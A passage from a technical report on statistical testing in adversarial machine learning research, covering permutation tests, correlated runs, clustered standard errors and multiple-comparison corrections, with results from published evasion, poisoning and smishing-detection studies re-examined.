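In a realistic case, they tested the actual elevation of 196 sites in Cameroon against a simulated, unrelated variable with the same spatial pattern as infections with the parasitic worm *Loa loa*. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to remove the effect of geographic distance using a third matrix, had a false positive rate of 27.5%. It uses linear regression to remove this effect, which leaves most of the spatial pattern in place.

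*Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos, 2023) partly defends the Mantel test. In its simulations, the false positive rate stayed correct when only one of the two variables was autocorrelated. Power was adequate for hypotheses about quantities defined only for pairs, such as the effort of travelling from one population to another. Earlier complaints about low power came from simulations that started with measurements on single objects and converted them into distances. Gradient alignment is a property of a pair, so those complaints are less relevant here.

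The concern about autocorrelation does apply here, because models from the same family, like neighbouring sites, probably resemble each other in both their gradients and their response to attacks. The ten configurations are five families with two settings each. A cautious analyst could relabel whole families, exchanging high-complexity models only with other high-complexity models and low only with low. Five families can be ordered in only 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.008. The poisoning experiments use four families, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so the smallest would be 0.04. Even this test is lenient, because three of the families are linear and more alike than the rest. To learn more about how alignment affects transfer in general, researchers would have to add new kinds of models.

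Guillot and Rousset recommend replacing the test with a regression model that describes the dependence explicitly. For attack data, the model could include a separate effect for each surrogate, target and family. It would also estimate how much alignment matters for a given surrogate and target, although ten configurations are few for estimating so many effects.

### Zero correlation and independence

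Shuffling has another problem, even with independent pairs. It tests the null hypothesis that alignment and error ratio are independent of each other. But the claim of interest is that higher alignment goes with a higher error ratio, and the natural null hypothesis for that claim is zero correlation. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

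Suppose pairs with average alignment all have average error ratios, while pairs with very high or very low alignment are equally likely to have very high or very low error ratios. The correlation is zero, but alignment affects the spread of the error ratios. A few extreme pairs dominate the sample correlation, so it varies more than it would if alignment and error ratio were independent. Shuffling removes this dependence, so the shuffled correlations vary too little.

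DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, work out how large the mismatch is. In large samples, the variance of the shuffled correlation is 1/n. If the true correlation is zero, the variance of the actual sample correlation is τ²/n, where

τ² = E[(X − μ_X)² (Y − μ_Y)²] / (σ_X² σ_Y²).

τ² equals 1 when the two quantities are independent, but it can take any value from zero to infinity when they are only uncorrelated. If τ² = 4, the sample correlation's true standard deviation is twice its standard deviation under shuffling, and a test at the 5% level rejects about 33% of the time. The test can also lead the researcher to report the wrong direction, because if the true correlation is slightly negative, nearly half of the rejections can come with a positive sample correlation.

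The solution is again to studentise, this time by dividing the correlation by an estimate of τ. The test is then valid in large samples when the null hypothesis is zero correlation. In the worst case that DiCiccio and Romano simulated, with 200 observations, the plain test rejected a true null hypothesis 29% of the time and the studentised test rejected it 7% of the time. With ten observations, the rates were 10% and 8%. In other cases τ² was below 1, and the plain test almost never rejected.

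Studentising the permutation test can change the conclusion. DiCiccio and Romano tested whether the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms were correlated, and got p = 0.039 with the plain test but 0.167 with the studentised one. For blood pressure and obesity in a sample of 30 heart patients, studentising lowered the p-value from 0.091 to 0.009.

Using ranks does not avoid the problem. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, show that the test of zero rank correlation in most statistical software is also incorrect in theory, and that it performs poorly in small samples or when the data are not normal. Kendall's coefficient can also be zero when the quantities are dependent. The distinction between zero correlation and independence is unlikely to matter for the evasion results of Demontis and colleagues, but it could matter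 for a correlation of 0.31. Studentising would not correct for dependence between pairs, because the proof assumes that the pairs are independent.

### Ten surrogates and a correlation of 0.5

Counting the wrong units can also make a null result look stronger than it is. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether a more robust surrogate produces attacks that transfer better. They ranked 68 defended image classifiers, most trained to resist attacks, by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box attacks. They divided the ranking into ten equal groups and picked one model at random from each. They used each of these ten surrogates to run nine kinds of attack against all the other defended models.

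For each kind of attack, Fenaux and colleagues correlated the surrogate's robustness with the success of its attacks. The nine coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the researchers concluded that robustness was "not a significant factor" in transfer.

Each coefficient is computed from only ten points, one per surrogate. Attacking dozens of targets measures a surrogate's transfer rate more precisely, but it does not add surrogates. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.5 and n = 10, z is 0.55 ± 0.74, which converts back to a range for r of −0.2 to 0.9. The data are compatible with no correlation and with a very strong one. With ten points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, and if the true value were 0.5, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting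 it. An 80% chance would take about 29 surrogates. Testing nine attacks does not increase the sample size, because they all use the same ten surrogates.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the effect of a surrogate's robustness may depend on the attack. Fenaux and colleagues used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model as surrogates. With the attack VNI-FGSM, the average attack error on defended targets was 23%, 29% and 28%, compared with 12% without an attack. With LGV, which continues to train the surrogate before attacking, it was 22%, 19% and 16%. These figures come from one surrogate per level, so they are only suggestive. But if transfer does peak at medium robustness for some attacks, a correlation coefficient could miss it, because a curve that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero.

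## Which observations are independent

The sign test counts runs, McNemar's test counts the inputs on which two models disagree, and a permutation test counts rearrangements of the results. All three assume that the observations are independent. In attack experiments they often aren't, because runs share training images, many attacks start from the same image, and one trained model supplies many results. The experiment then contains less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, and the p-value is too small.

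If n results each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For ten runs and ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 1.9, so the ten runs are worth about five independent ones. At this correlation, no number of runs is worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent ones.

### Runs that share images

Demontis and colleagues do not state which pool their handwritten digits came from. Each evasion run used 5,900 images to train the targets and another 5,900 to train the surrogates, and MNIST's training set has exactly 11,800 eights and nines (5,851 and 5,949). Each run therefore probably split the same 11,800 images at random into two halves, so the targets of any two runs would have had about half their training images in common. If the 1,000 attacked images came from the 1,983 eights and nines in MNIST's test set, two runs shared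 about half of those as well.

Given a fixed pool of images, ten random splits are independent of each other, so a small p-value is good evidence that the same model would do worse in most further splits of that pool. It is weaker evidence about new images, because the splits overlap and any peculiarity of the pool biases all ten runs in the same direction.

The problem is smaller when each run uses a small part of the pool. The poisoning runs on the digits had 500 training images each, so two runs would share about 4% of them. On the faces, each run drew 300 training images from 1,288, so two runs would share about 23%.

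An analyst with enough data can avoid the overlap by splitting the data into separate training sets, one per run, which Dietterich describes as an option for large datasets. Ten runs on the digits would leave each target and each surrogate with 590 training images. Small surrogate sets may work, since Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred about as well when the surrogates had 20% of their usual training data, or 1,180 images. But the conclusion would apply to targets trained on 590 images, and regularisation may matter more or less for them than for targets trained on 5,900.

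### Dietterich's simulations

The resampled t-test was the most popular way to compare two learning algorithms when Dietterich wrote in 1998. The analyst randomly splits one dataset into training and test data, usually about 30 times, trains both algorithms on each training set, and applies a paired t-test to the differences in error. The ten runs of Demontis and colleagues follow a similar design, with a sign test instead of the t-test.

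Dietterich compared this test with four others in a simulation that used no real learning algorithms. Each example in an artificial population had one probability of being misclassified by algorithm A and another of being misclassified by algorithm B. A was better on half the population and B was better by the same amount on the other half, so their overall error rates were equal and every rejection was a Type I error. In each of 1,000 trials, he drew a small dataset from the population and applied all five tests at the 5% level.

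The resampled t-test did worst. A small dataset rarely contains equal numbers of examples from the two halves. If it has a few more on which A is better, A tends to come out ahead in most splits, and this consistency inflates the t statistic. Suppose the dataset has 300 examples, the error probabilities are 5% and 15%, and each split sets aside 100 examples for testing. These numbers imply that the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time with 30 splits, 24% of the time with 100, and almost always with enough splits. In Dietterich's simulation, more splits also produced more false positives.

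The simulation left out the effect of overlapping training sets, so Dietterich also ran a real decision-tree algorithm and a nearest-neighbour classifier on three datasets. On each dataset, he impaired the better one until their average error rates matched. He excluded the resampled t-test because it had done too badly in the simulation. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Test | Type I error | Dietterich's advice |
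|---|---|---|
| Resampled t-test | Far above 5% | Never use |
| Unpaired test of two proportions | Above 5% in some simulations, acceptable on real data | Never use |
| t-test on tenfold cross-validation | Acceptable in the simulation, up to about 10% on real data | Use only if missing a real difference is the greater concern |
| McNemar's test | Never above 5% | Use if the algorithms can run only once |
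| 5×2 cross-validation test | Acceptable | Use if the algorithms can run ten times |

Tenfold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The test sets are separate, but any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples. This overlap explains the excess of false positives on real data.

The two tests Dietterich recommends have limited power. On one dataset, they detected a difference of ten percentage points only about a third of the time. Dietterich called his conclusions tentative because they came from two algorithms and three datasets.

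### The 5×2 cross-validation test

Dietterich proposed this test to measure the effect of the training data without heavy overlap between training sets. To apply it to attacks, the analyst divides the data into two random halves, trains a high- and a low-complexity model on the first half, attacks both with images from the second, and records the difference in attack error. Swapping the halves gives another difference. The analyst does this for five random divisions in total, which takes ten trainings per model, as many as Demontis and colleagues needed for ten runs.

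If a division gives differences d₁ and d₂, its estimated variance is s² = (d₁ − d₂)²/2. The test statistic is

t = (first difference) / √(mean of the five s²),

and the analyst compares it with the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The numerator is a single difference because, in Dietterich's early trials, the mean over all folds was sometimes badly off and produced large values of t by accident. The two training sets within a division share no examples. Different divisions still reuse the same data, so the test is only approximate.

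The single difference in the numerator is also a weakness. Suppose the five divisions give these (invented) pairs of differences in percentage points:

(4, 6), (5, 3), (7, 3), (2, 6), (5, 5).

The values of s² are 2, 2, 8, 8 and 0, with a mean of 4, so t = 4/√4 = 2.0 and p = 0.10. If the analyst had happened to make the third division first, the numerator would have been 7, giving t = 3.5 and p = 0.02. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not affect it, and proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

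F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / (2 × sum of the five s²).

Here F = 234/40 = 5.85, which gives p of about 0.03 under the F-distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. The order of the divisions doesn't affect this result. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had a lower Type I error and more power than the original, so there is little reason to prefer the original.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

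Nadeau and Bengio kept the resampled t-test and corrected its variance. Their starting point is that the spread between overlapping runs is misleadingly small. If the J differences each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the sample variance S² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the runs have in common doesn't appear as a difference between them. The true variance of the mean difference is therefore, on average,

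S² · [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The ordinary t-test leaves out the second term. The data can't supply ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio suggest using the share of the data that goes into the test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test). The corrected variance is then

(1/J + n_test/n_train) · S².

For the evasion runs on the digits, J = 10, n_test = 1,000 and n_train = 5,900. The bracket is 0.1 + 0.169 = 0.269 instead of 0.1, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of √2.69, or about 1.6. The suggested value of ρ is 1,000/6,900, or 0.145. At that correlation, the ten runs are about as informative as four independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be only about as informative as seven.

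In the invented ten-run example from the section on permutation tests, the mean difference was 5.3 points and the standard deviation was 4.0. An ordinary paired t-test gives t = 4.2 and p = 0.002, while the corrected test gives t = 2.6 and p = 0.03.

The correction can't be applied directly to a sign test, which has no estimated variance to enlarge, but correlated runs still make lopsided splits more common than they would be under the binomial distribution. As a rough estimate, if the differences are normally distributed and every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.145, a ten-run sign test would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time instead of 2.1%. The p-value would be about 0.02 instead of 0.002 for ten wins out of ten, and about 0.10 instead of 0.02 for a 9–1 split.

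All ten p-values for evasion on the digits were below 0.01 and probably came from unanimous runs, so they would remain significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. The 9–1 splits elsewhere in Demontis and colleagues' results would lose significance if those runs were correlated to the same degree. This does not cast doubt on the largest effects, such as the 77-point gap between the two linear SVMs, because a peculiarity in the pool of digits could hardly produce a gap that large.

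These figures only indicate the scale of the problem, because the formula assumes that every image not used for training goes into the test set, which was not true in any of these experiments. For the poisoning runs on the digits, with 500 training and 1,000 test images, the formula would multiply the standard error by 4.6, even though two such runs probably shared very few images.

A better formula would still need a value for ρ from outside the data. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation result is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Demšar lists several other attempted corrections, including one by Remco Bouckaert that replaces the theoretical degrees of freedom with values found by experiment. Separate training sets are more reliable when there is enough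 data for them.

### One trained pair

Training each model once and attacking it with thousands of inputs avoids overlapping runs, but it yields only one example of what each training procedure can produce. Dietterich therefore recommends McNemar's test for comparing algorithms only if the training data and the algorithms' internal randomness are likely to have little effect.

McNemar's test did well in Dietterich's experiments partly because the test sets were small, so the choice of test examples caused much of the total variation. With larger test sets, it causes a smaller share. Suppose two training procedures produce equally vulnerable models on average, but a model's attack error varies across retraining runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and any two models disagree on about 10% of inputs. The table gives the chance that McNemar's test finds a significant difference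 between one model from each procedure.

| Attacked inputs | Chance of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Most of these results reflect a real difference between the two trained models. The mistake is to attribute that difference to the training procedures, and collecting more inputs makes this mistake more likely.

Retraining can change the outcomes of transfer attacks considerably. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs, with attack settings matched between the surrogates, and checked whether each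 matching pair of examples had the same effect on each target.

The two surrogates, which had different starting weights, agreed in 80% of cases. Much of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Among examples that fooled at least one target when made with at least one of the surrogates, agreement was only 27%. For attacks that also had to produce a particular wrong label, the figures were 82% and 14%.

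Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a given example will transfer. It is less clear how this affects comparisons of averages, because outcomes that change in both directions can cancel out and leave the transfer rate about the same, and two surrogates are too few to show how much the rate varies. The experiment does show that which examples transfer from a surrogate depends partly on its starting weights. A McNemar test comparing transfers from one high-complexity and one low-complexity surrogate will therefore count some disagreements that would have occurred between two surrogates of the same kind.

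Regularisation can also affect how much a model changes when it is retrained. Demontis and colleagues trained each surrogate on ten different training sets and measured the variance of its loss at the attacked points. Within a classifier family, high-complexity surrogates tended to have higher variance. A single training run is therefore probably less representative of a weakly regularised model than of a strongly regularised one.

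With a limited budget, it usually pays to train more models and attack each one fewer times. If an analyst trains R models and attacks each with n different inputs, the variance of the average attack error is about

σ_train²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn),

where σ_train is the standard deviation caused by retraining and p is the average attack error. For p = 30% and σ_train = 2 points, attacking one model with 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Attacking ten models with 100 inputs each gives 1.6 points for the same number of attacks, although it requires nine more trainings.

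### Several attacks on the same image

Large attack experiments often reuse each image many times. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how attacks transferred between seven image classifiers. They put each of 19,025 photographs through two kinds of attack and 42 combinations of surrogate and target, producing 1,598,100 outcomes. The outcomes depended heavily on the photograph. No attack transferred to any model for 3,445 of the photographs, while ordinary noise or a change in contrast was enough to make at least one model misclassify 9,392 of them.

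Ozbulak and colleagues found that the transfer success rate could differ by up to 12.5% between random samples of 1,000 photographs, but this is an extreme value. For one surrogate and one target, two random samples of this size would differ by more than about 4.4 percentage points in only 5% of cases, even at a success rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. A typical experiment uses only one such sample, and an analyst who pools all 42 combinations of surrogate and target may seem to have 42,000 observations when there are only 1,000 photographs.

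The loss of information can be severe when the attacks are very similar. In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits and measured the share of 100 target networks that each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the examples but only 0.02, on average, among examples made from the same digit. The correlation between two examples from one digit was therefore about 1 − 0.02²/0.18² ≈ 0.99. By the formula at the start of this section, the 100,000 examples give about as much information about the average transfer rate as 1,000 independent ones. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.19, and 10,000 examples give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

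Clustered standard errors take this into account. They treat all the results from one image as a cluster and assume that only the clusters are independent. Let dᵢ be the difference between two models' outcomes in attack i, N the number of attacks and d̄ the mean difference. The ordinary standard error squares each deviation and then adds up the squares. The clustered one first adds up the deviations within each cluster:

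SE = (1/N) · √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (dᵢ − d̄))² ].

If results in the same cluster tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up, and the clustered standard error is larger than the one that assumes independence. The two standard errors are about equal when results within clusters are unrelated.

Suppose an analyst attacks models A and B ten times on each of 100 digits, using different random starting points. On 12 digits A is fooled every time and B never is, on six digits the reverse happens, and on the rest the models behave alike. A's error rate under attack is therefore six points higher than B's. McNemar's test on all 1,000 pairs of attacks compares 120 pairs in which only A was fooled with 60 in which only B was, and gives p ≈ 0.00001. The ordinary standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, but clustering by digit raises it to 4.2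 points, which gives p ≈ 0.15. The larger p-value is the right one, because the ten attempts on each digit only repeated the same result.

A permutation test can handle clusters by swapping the labels of all ten attempts on a digit together. This works better when there are few clusters, because clustered standard errors are then unreliable and usually too small.

The same methods apply to language model tests in which several questions are about the same passage or several attacks target the same harmful request. Clustering by task would have given Li and colleagues a more realistic p-value for their pooled result, but it would not have shown whether their defence works on other models.

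### Combinations of models and attacks

Some studies go a step further and treat each combination of a model and an attack as an observation. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, compared detectors of smishing, which is phishing by text message. Three detectors were "classical" (a random forest, the tree-based method XGBoost and a neural network that reads whole words) and two were transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The attacks disguised characters, changed spacing and punctuation, or switched between English and Swahili. For each combination, the researchers calculated how much of the detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed messages and false alarms, was lost under attack. These are the losses at the highest attack intensity, with the averages added here:

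| Detector | Characters | Spacing | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 89% | 70% | 85% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% | 72% |
| Word-based network | 49% | 72% | 27% | 49% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% | 17% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% | 21% |

Chiuseni and colleagues applied a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to the nine classical results and the six transformer results. The classical loss was larger in 50 of the 54 possible pairings, which gives p = 0.0024.

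This p-value assumes 15 independent results, but there were only five detectors, each trained once on the same data split. The random forest's three losses all depend on the same trained model and the same clean F1 score. All 15 results also come from one test set with about 71 malicious messages. If those messages happened to be unusually easy to disguise from classical detectors, that would affect all nine classical results.

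Averaging the three losses for each detector leaves five observations, three from classical detectors and two from transformers. Every classical average is higher than both transformer averages. But there are only ten ways to choose which two of the five detectors are the transformers, so a rank test cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.10, and no result could have been significant. With four detectors of each kind, a complete separation like this one would be significant, with a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

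A mixed model is an alternative that keeps all 15 results. It describes the loss of detector m under attack a as

loss = β₀ + β₁ · (1 if m is a transformer, otherwise 0) + (effect of attack a) + u_m + e,

where u_m is a random effect shared by all the results of detector m, and e is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference between transformers and classical detectors. Because the model estimates how much detectors of the same kind differ from each other, it doesn't mistake three results from one detector for three detectors. Here every detector faced every attack, so the test of β₁ is equivalent to a t-test on the five averages. That test gives t = 3.7 with three degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 (calculated here from the published losses).

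This is significant but much weaker evidence than 0.0024, and it assumes that the random effects are normally distributed, which can't be confirmed with only five detectors. Mixed models are more useful in larger or less regular experiments, for example when some detectors face only some of the attacks. They can also include random effects for messages or training runs.

The difference in robustness may well be real. The transformers faced attacks aimed at the words they attended to most, because untargeted attacks had reduced their F1 scores by less than 3%. The classical detectors faced only untargeted attacks, and their scores still fell far more. But the evidence for a general difference between classical detectors and transformers comes from five trained models, and adding a fourth or fifth kind of attack would not increase that number.

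## Multiple comparisons

A test at the 5% level carries up to a 5% risk of a false positive, and a study that runs many tests takes this risk many times. Salzberg describes a study that compared 14 classifier variants with a default classifier on 11 datasets, using 154 t-tests at the 0.05 level. Even if no variant had differed from the default, the study would have produced 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 significant results on average. If the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one would have been

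1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ = 99.96%.

The average of 7.7 false positives doesn't depend on how the tests are related, but the 99.96% probability of at least one does. If the default classifier happened to do badly on one dataset's test examples, all 14 comparisons on that dataset would be biased in the same direction. In the extreme case, where the 14 tests on each dataset always agree, there are only 11 independent chances of a false positive, and the probability of at least one falls to 43%.

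The usual remedy is to require smaller p-values. For the 36 tests of Demontis and colleagues, some corrections leave no significant results and others leave 31, but several reasonable methods agree on 27.

### Two error rates

Let R be the number of null hypotheses an analyst rejects and V the number of those that are true. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests:

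FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where the maximum avoids dividing by zero when there are no rejections. If 20 comparisons come out significant and one of them is a false positive, the analyst has made a familywise error, but 95% of the findings are correct.

When every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so controlling it is a weaker guarantee. Hemerik (2026) stresses in *Multiple Testing* that this control limits only the average proportion of false rejections over repeated studies. With a false discovery rate of 5%, half or more of the rejections could still be false in up to 10% of studies.

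Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for evaluating learning algorithms because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable. This is a weak objection, since a familywise level of 5% is also a choice. Which error rate to control should depend on how much harm a single false positive would do. If a paper recommends one defence because of one significant result, that result has to be right, but a few mistakes do little harm in a survey of hundreds of combinations of models and attacks.

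### Five corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m and rejects a null hypothesis if its p-value is at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most m × α/m = α. This bound holds for any dependence between the tests.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/m. If it is at or below that threshold, the analyst compares the next smallest with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. It also never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

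Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. The analyst compares it with α, the next largest with α/2, and so on, until a p-value is at or below its threshold. The analyst then rejects that null hypothesis and those of all smaller p-values. This procedure can reject more hypotheses than Holm's, but Demšar warns that the familywise error rate may exceed α under some forms of dependence.

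The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m,

and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence means, roughly, that when the p-value of a true null hypothesis is low, the other p-values tend to be low too.

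Without that assumption, the false discovery rate can be higher. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) gives the worst-case bound, which multiplies α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 36 tests, this sum is 4.17, so the bound is 21% instead of 5%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides α by the same sum before applying the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, so it is valid under any dependence between the tests.

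Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.20 and 0.72:

| Procedure | Error rate | Dependence allowed | Rejections in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Familywise | Any | 1 |
| Holm | Familywise | Any | 2 |
| Hochberg | Familywise | Independence, many kinds of positive dependence | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery | Independence, positive dependence | 3 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery | Any | 1 |

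Choosing between Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli is often difficult because researchers can rarely prove positive dependence. *A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) recommends Benjamini–Yekutieli for pairwise comparisons, where every model appears in several tests. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) calls Benjamini–Yekutieli much more conservative than Benjamini–Hochberg and notes that researchers often use the latter even when positive dependence does not hold. Hemerik thinks Benjamini–Hochberg often controls the false discovery rate in practice, especially with two-sided p-values. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) mentions refinements of Benjamini–Hochberg that, under positive dependence, never reject fewer hypotheses than the original and sometimes reject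 more.

### The 36 tests of Demontis and colleagues

Of the 36 p-values Demontis and colleagues reported, 27 were below 0.01, four were 0.02 and five were above 0.05, so 31 comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level without a correction. At that level, the ten-run sign test has a false-positive rate of only about 0.021. If regularisation had made no difference anywhere, we would expect about 0.8 significant results (36 × 0.021), so chance alone can't plausibly explain 31.

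The table shows how many results stay significant at the 5% level under different corrections. The counts are calculated for this report, assuming that the 27 smallest p-values come from ten wins in ten runs (p = 0.00195) and the four entries of 0.02 come from 9–1 splits (p = 0.0215).

| Correction | Significant results |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Bonferroni, all 36 tests | 0 |
| Holm, all 36 tests | 0 |
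| Hochberg, all 36 tests | 27 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all 36 tests | 31 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, all 36 tests | 27 |
| Holm, separately for white-box and transfer attacks | 27 |
| Holm, separately for evasion and poisoning | 29 |
| Holm, separately for each of the eight combinations of attack and dataset | 31 |

Bonferroni over all 36 tests requires p ≤ 0.05/36 = 0.0014. The smallest attainable p-value with ten runs is 0.00195, so no result could have passed, including the 77-point gap between the two linear SVMs. Holm's method applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so it also rejects nothing. The lack of significant results under both corrections is due to the number of runs and is not evidence about regularisation.

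Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but passes 27 results. It starts from the largest p-value. The nine largest exceed their thresholds, but the tenth, 0.00195, is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so that result and the remaining 26 pass. Demšar cites a report that such procedures differ little in practice, but this does not hold when many tests are tied at the smallest attainable p-value. Hochberg's procedure needs an extra assumption, which is probably reasonable here because Hemerik notes that it is quite hard to find a form of dependence that violates the inequality behind it. However, nobody has shown that the assumption holds for these tests.

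One more run would have avoided the problem. Eleven wins in eleven runs give p = 2/2,048 = 0.00098, which passes Bonferroni for up to 51 tests. In general, a unanimous result survives Bonferroni if the number of runs is at least

1 + log₂(m/α).

After correction for multiple comparisons, a binomial test needs at least 11 runs to reach significance with 36 tests, and 13 runs with Salzberg's 154. Researchers can calculate this before the experiment. Switching to a permutation test would not have helped, because its smallest possible p-value is the same.

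Robert Tarone proposed a correction in 1990 for tests with a limited set of possible p-values. A test that cannot reach the corrected threshold cannot produce a false positive, so the analyst need not count it. The analyst finds the smallest number K such that at most K tests can reach α/K, and uses α/K as the threshold. This works well when some tests have much less data than others. Here all 36 tests have ten runs and, without ties, the same smallest possible p-value. At K = 25 the threshold is 0.002, which all 36 tests can reach, so K is too small. At K = 26 the threshold is 0.0019, which none can reach, so the method rejects nothing. It would have helped only if ties had raised the smallest possible p-value above 0.002 in at least 11 of the tests.

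### Which tests belong in one set

Holm's procedure gives anywhere from 0 to 31 significant results on the same 36 tests, depending on how the tests are grouped. An analyst who sees the p-values before choosing the grouping can therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

A correction should cover all the tests of a single claim. Demontis and colleagues claimed that high-complexity target models are more vulnerable to white-box attacks, and that low-complexity surrogate models usually give attacks that transfer better. They tested each claim 18 times. Correcting for the 18 tests of each claim leaves 15 significant results for targets and 12 for surrogates, although two of the 12 go against the claim. Correcting separately within each of the eight combinations of attack and dataset is less strict, because it limits the familywise error rate to 5% for each combination, but the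 rate for the whole paper could be as high as 40%.

Whether a correction is needed also depends on whether the claim is about at least one classifier family or all of them. Suppose a paper tests five families and concludes that regularisation matters in at least one because one test was significant. Each extra test was another chance to reach that conclusion by mistake, so the analyst needs a correction. Now suppose the paper claims that regularisation matters in all five families only if all five tests are significant. If the claim is false, at least one null hypothesis is true, and its test has at most a 5% chance of being significant. The chance that all five are significant can't be higher, so no correction is needed. Hemerik uses the same reasoning for equivalence tests, which require two one-sided results.

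By this argument, the claim that regularisation matters in all 20 evasion comparisons holds at the 5% level without any correction. Every test was significant, with a largest p-value of about 0.02, and the averages all differed in the predicted direction. The same claim fails for the 18 white-box tests, because the p-value for logistic classifiers on the faces was 0.10.

Consistency can also be evidence when individual results are weak. Demšar imagines algorithm A beating algorithm B on 1,000 datasets, with no significant difference on any of them. Chance could explain any one of these wins but not all of them, so he objects to counting only the significant ones. A pattern predicted from theory in advance and found in every family needs less correction than one surprising result picked out of 36.

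How much less depends on how independent the families are. Demšar's example assumes 1,000 independent experiments. The five families of Demontis and colleagues used the same data in each run, and three of them are linear classifiers, so they provide fewer than five independent confirmations. Consistency also counts as support only if the prediction could have failed. For transferred poisoning attacks on the digits, the high-complexity surrogate did better in two families and worse in the other two, so consistency doesn't support the prediction there.

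### Permuting all the tests together

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a permutation method that uses the actual dependence, and it suits models that share runs.

Demontis and colleagues attacked five pairs of models in the same ten runs. In each run, the analyst either keeps the labels "high" and "low" or swaps them for all five families at once, which gives the same 1,024 patterns as a single sign-flip test. For every pattern, the analyst calculates a test statistic for each family, such as the size of the gap between wins and losses, and records only the largest of the five. A family's corrected p-value is the share of patterns in which this maximum is at least as large as the family's own observed statistic. The analyst can then remove any rejected hypotheses and repeat the procedure with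 the rest, as in Holm's method.

Swapping the labels of a whole run preserves the relationships between families. If the families tend to agree, their statistics are large under the same patterns of swaps, so taking the maximum over five families raises the significance threshold very little. If they are unrelated, their statistics are large under different patterns, and the threshold rises almost as much as under Bonferroni.

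When all five families have unanimous results, the method gives the same p-value as a single test. Any pattern of swaps gives all five families the same gap between wins and losses, so the maximum gap reaches ten only in the observed pattern and its mirror image. The corrected p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or 0.002. Bonferroni would raise it to 0.01.

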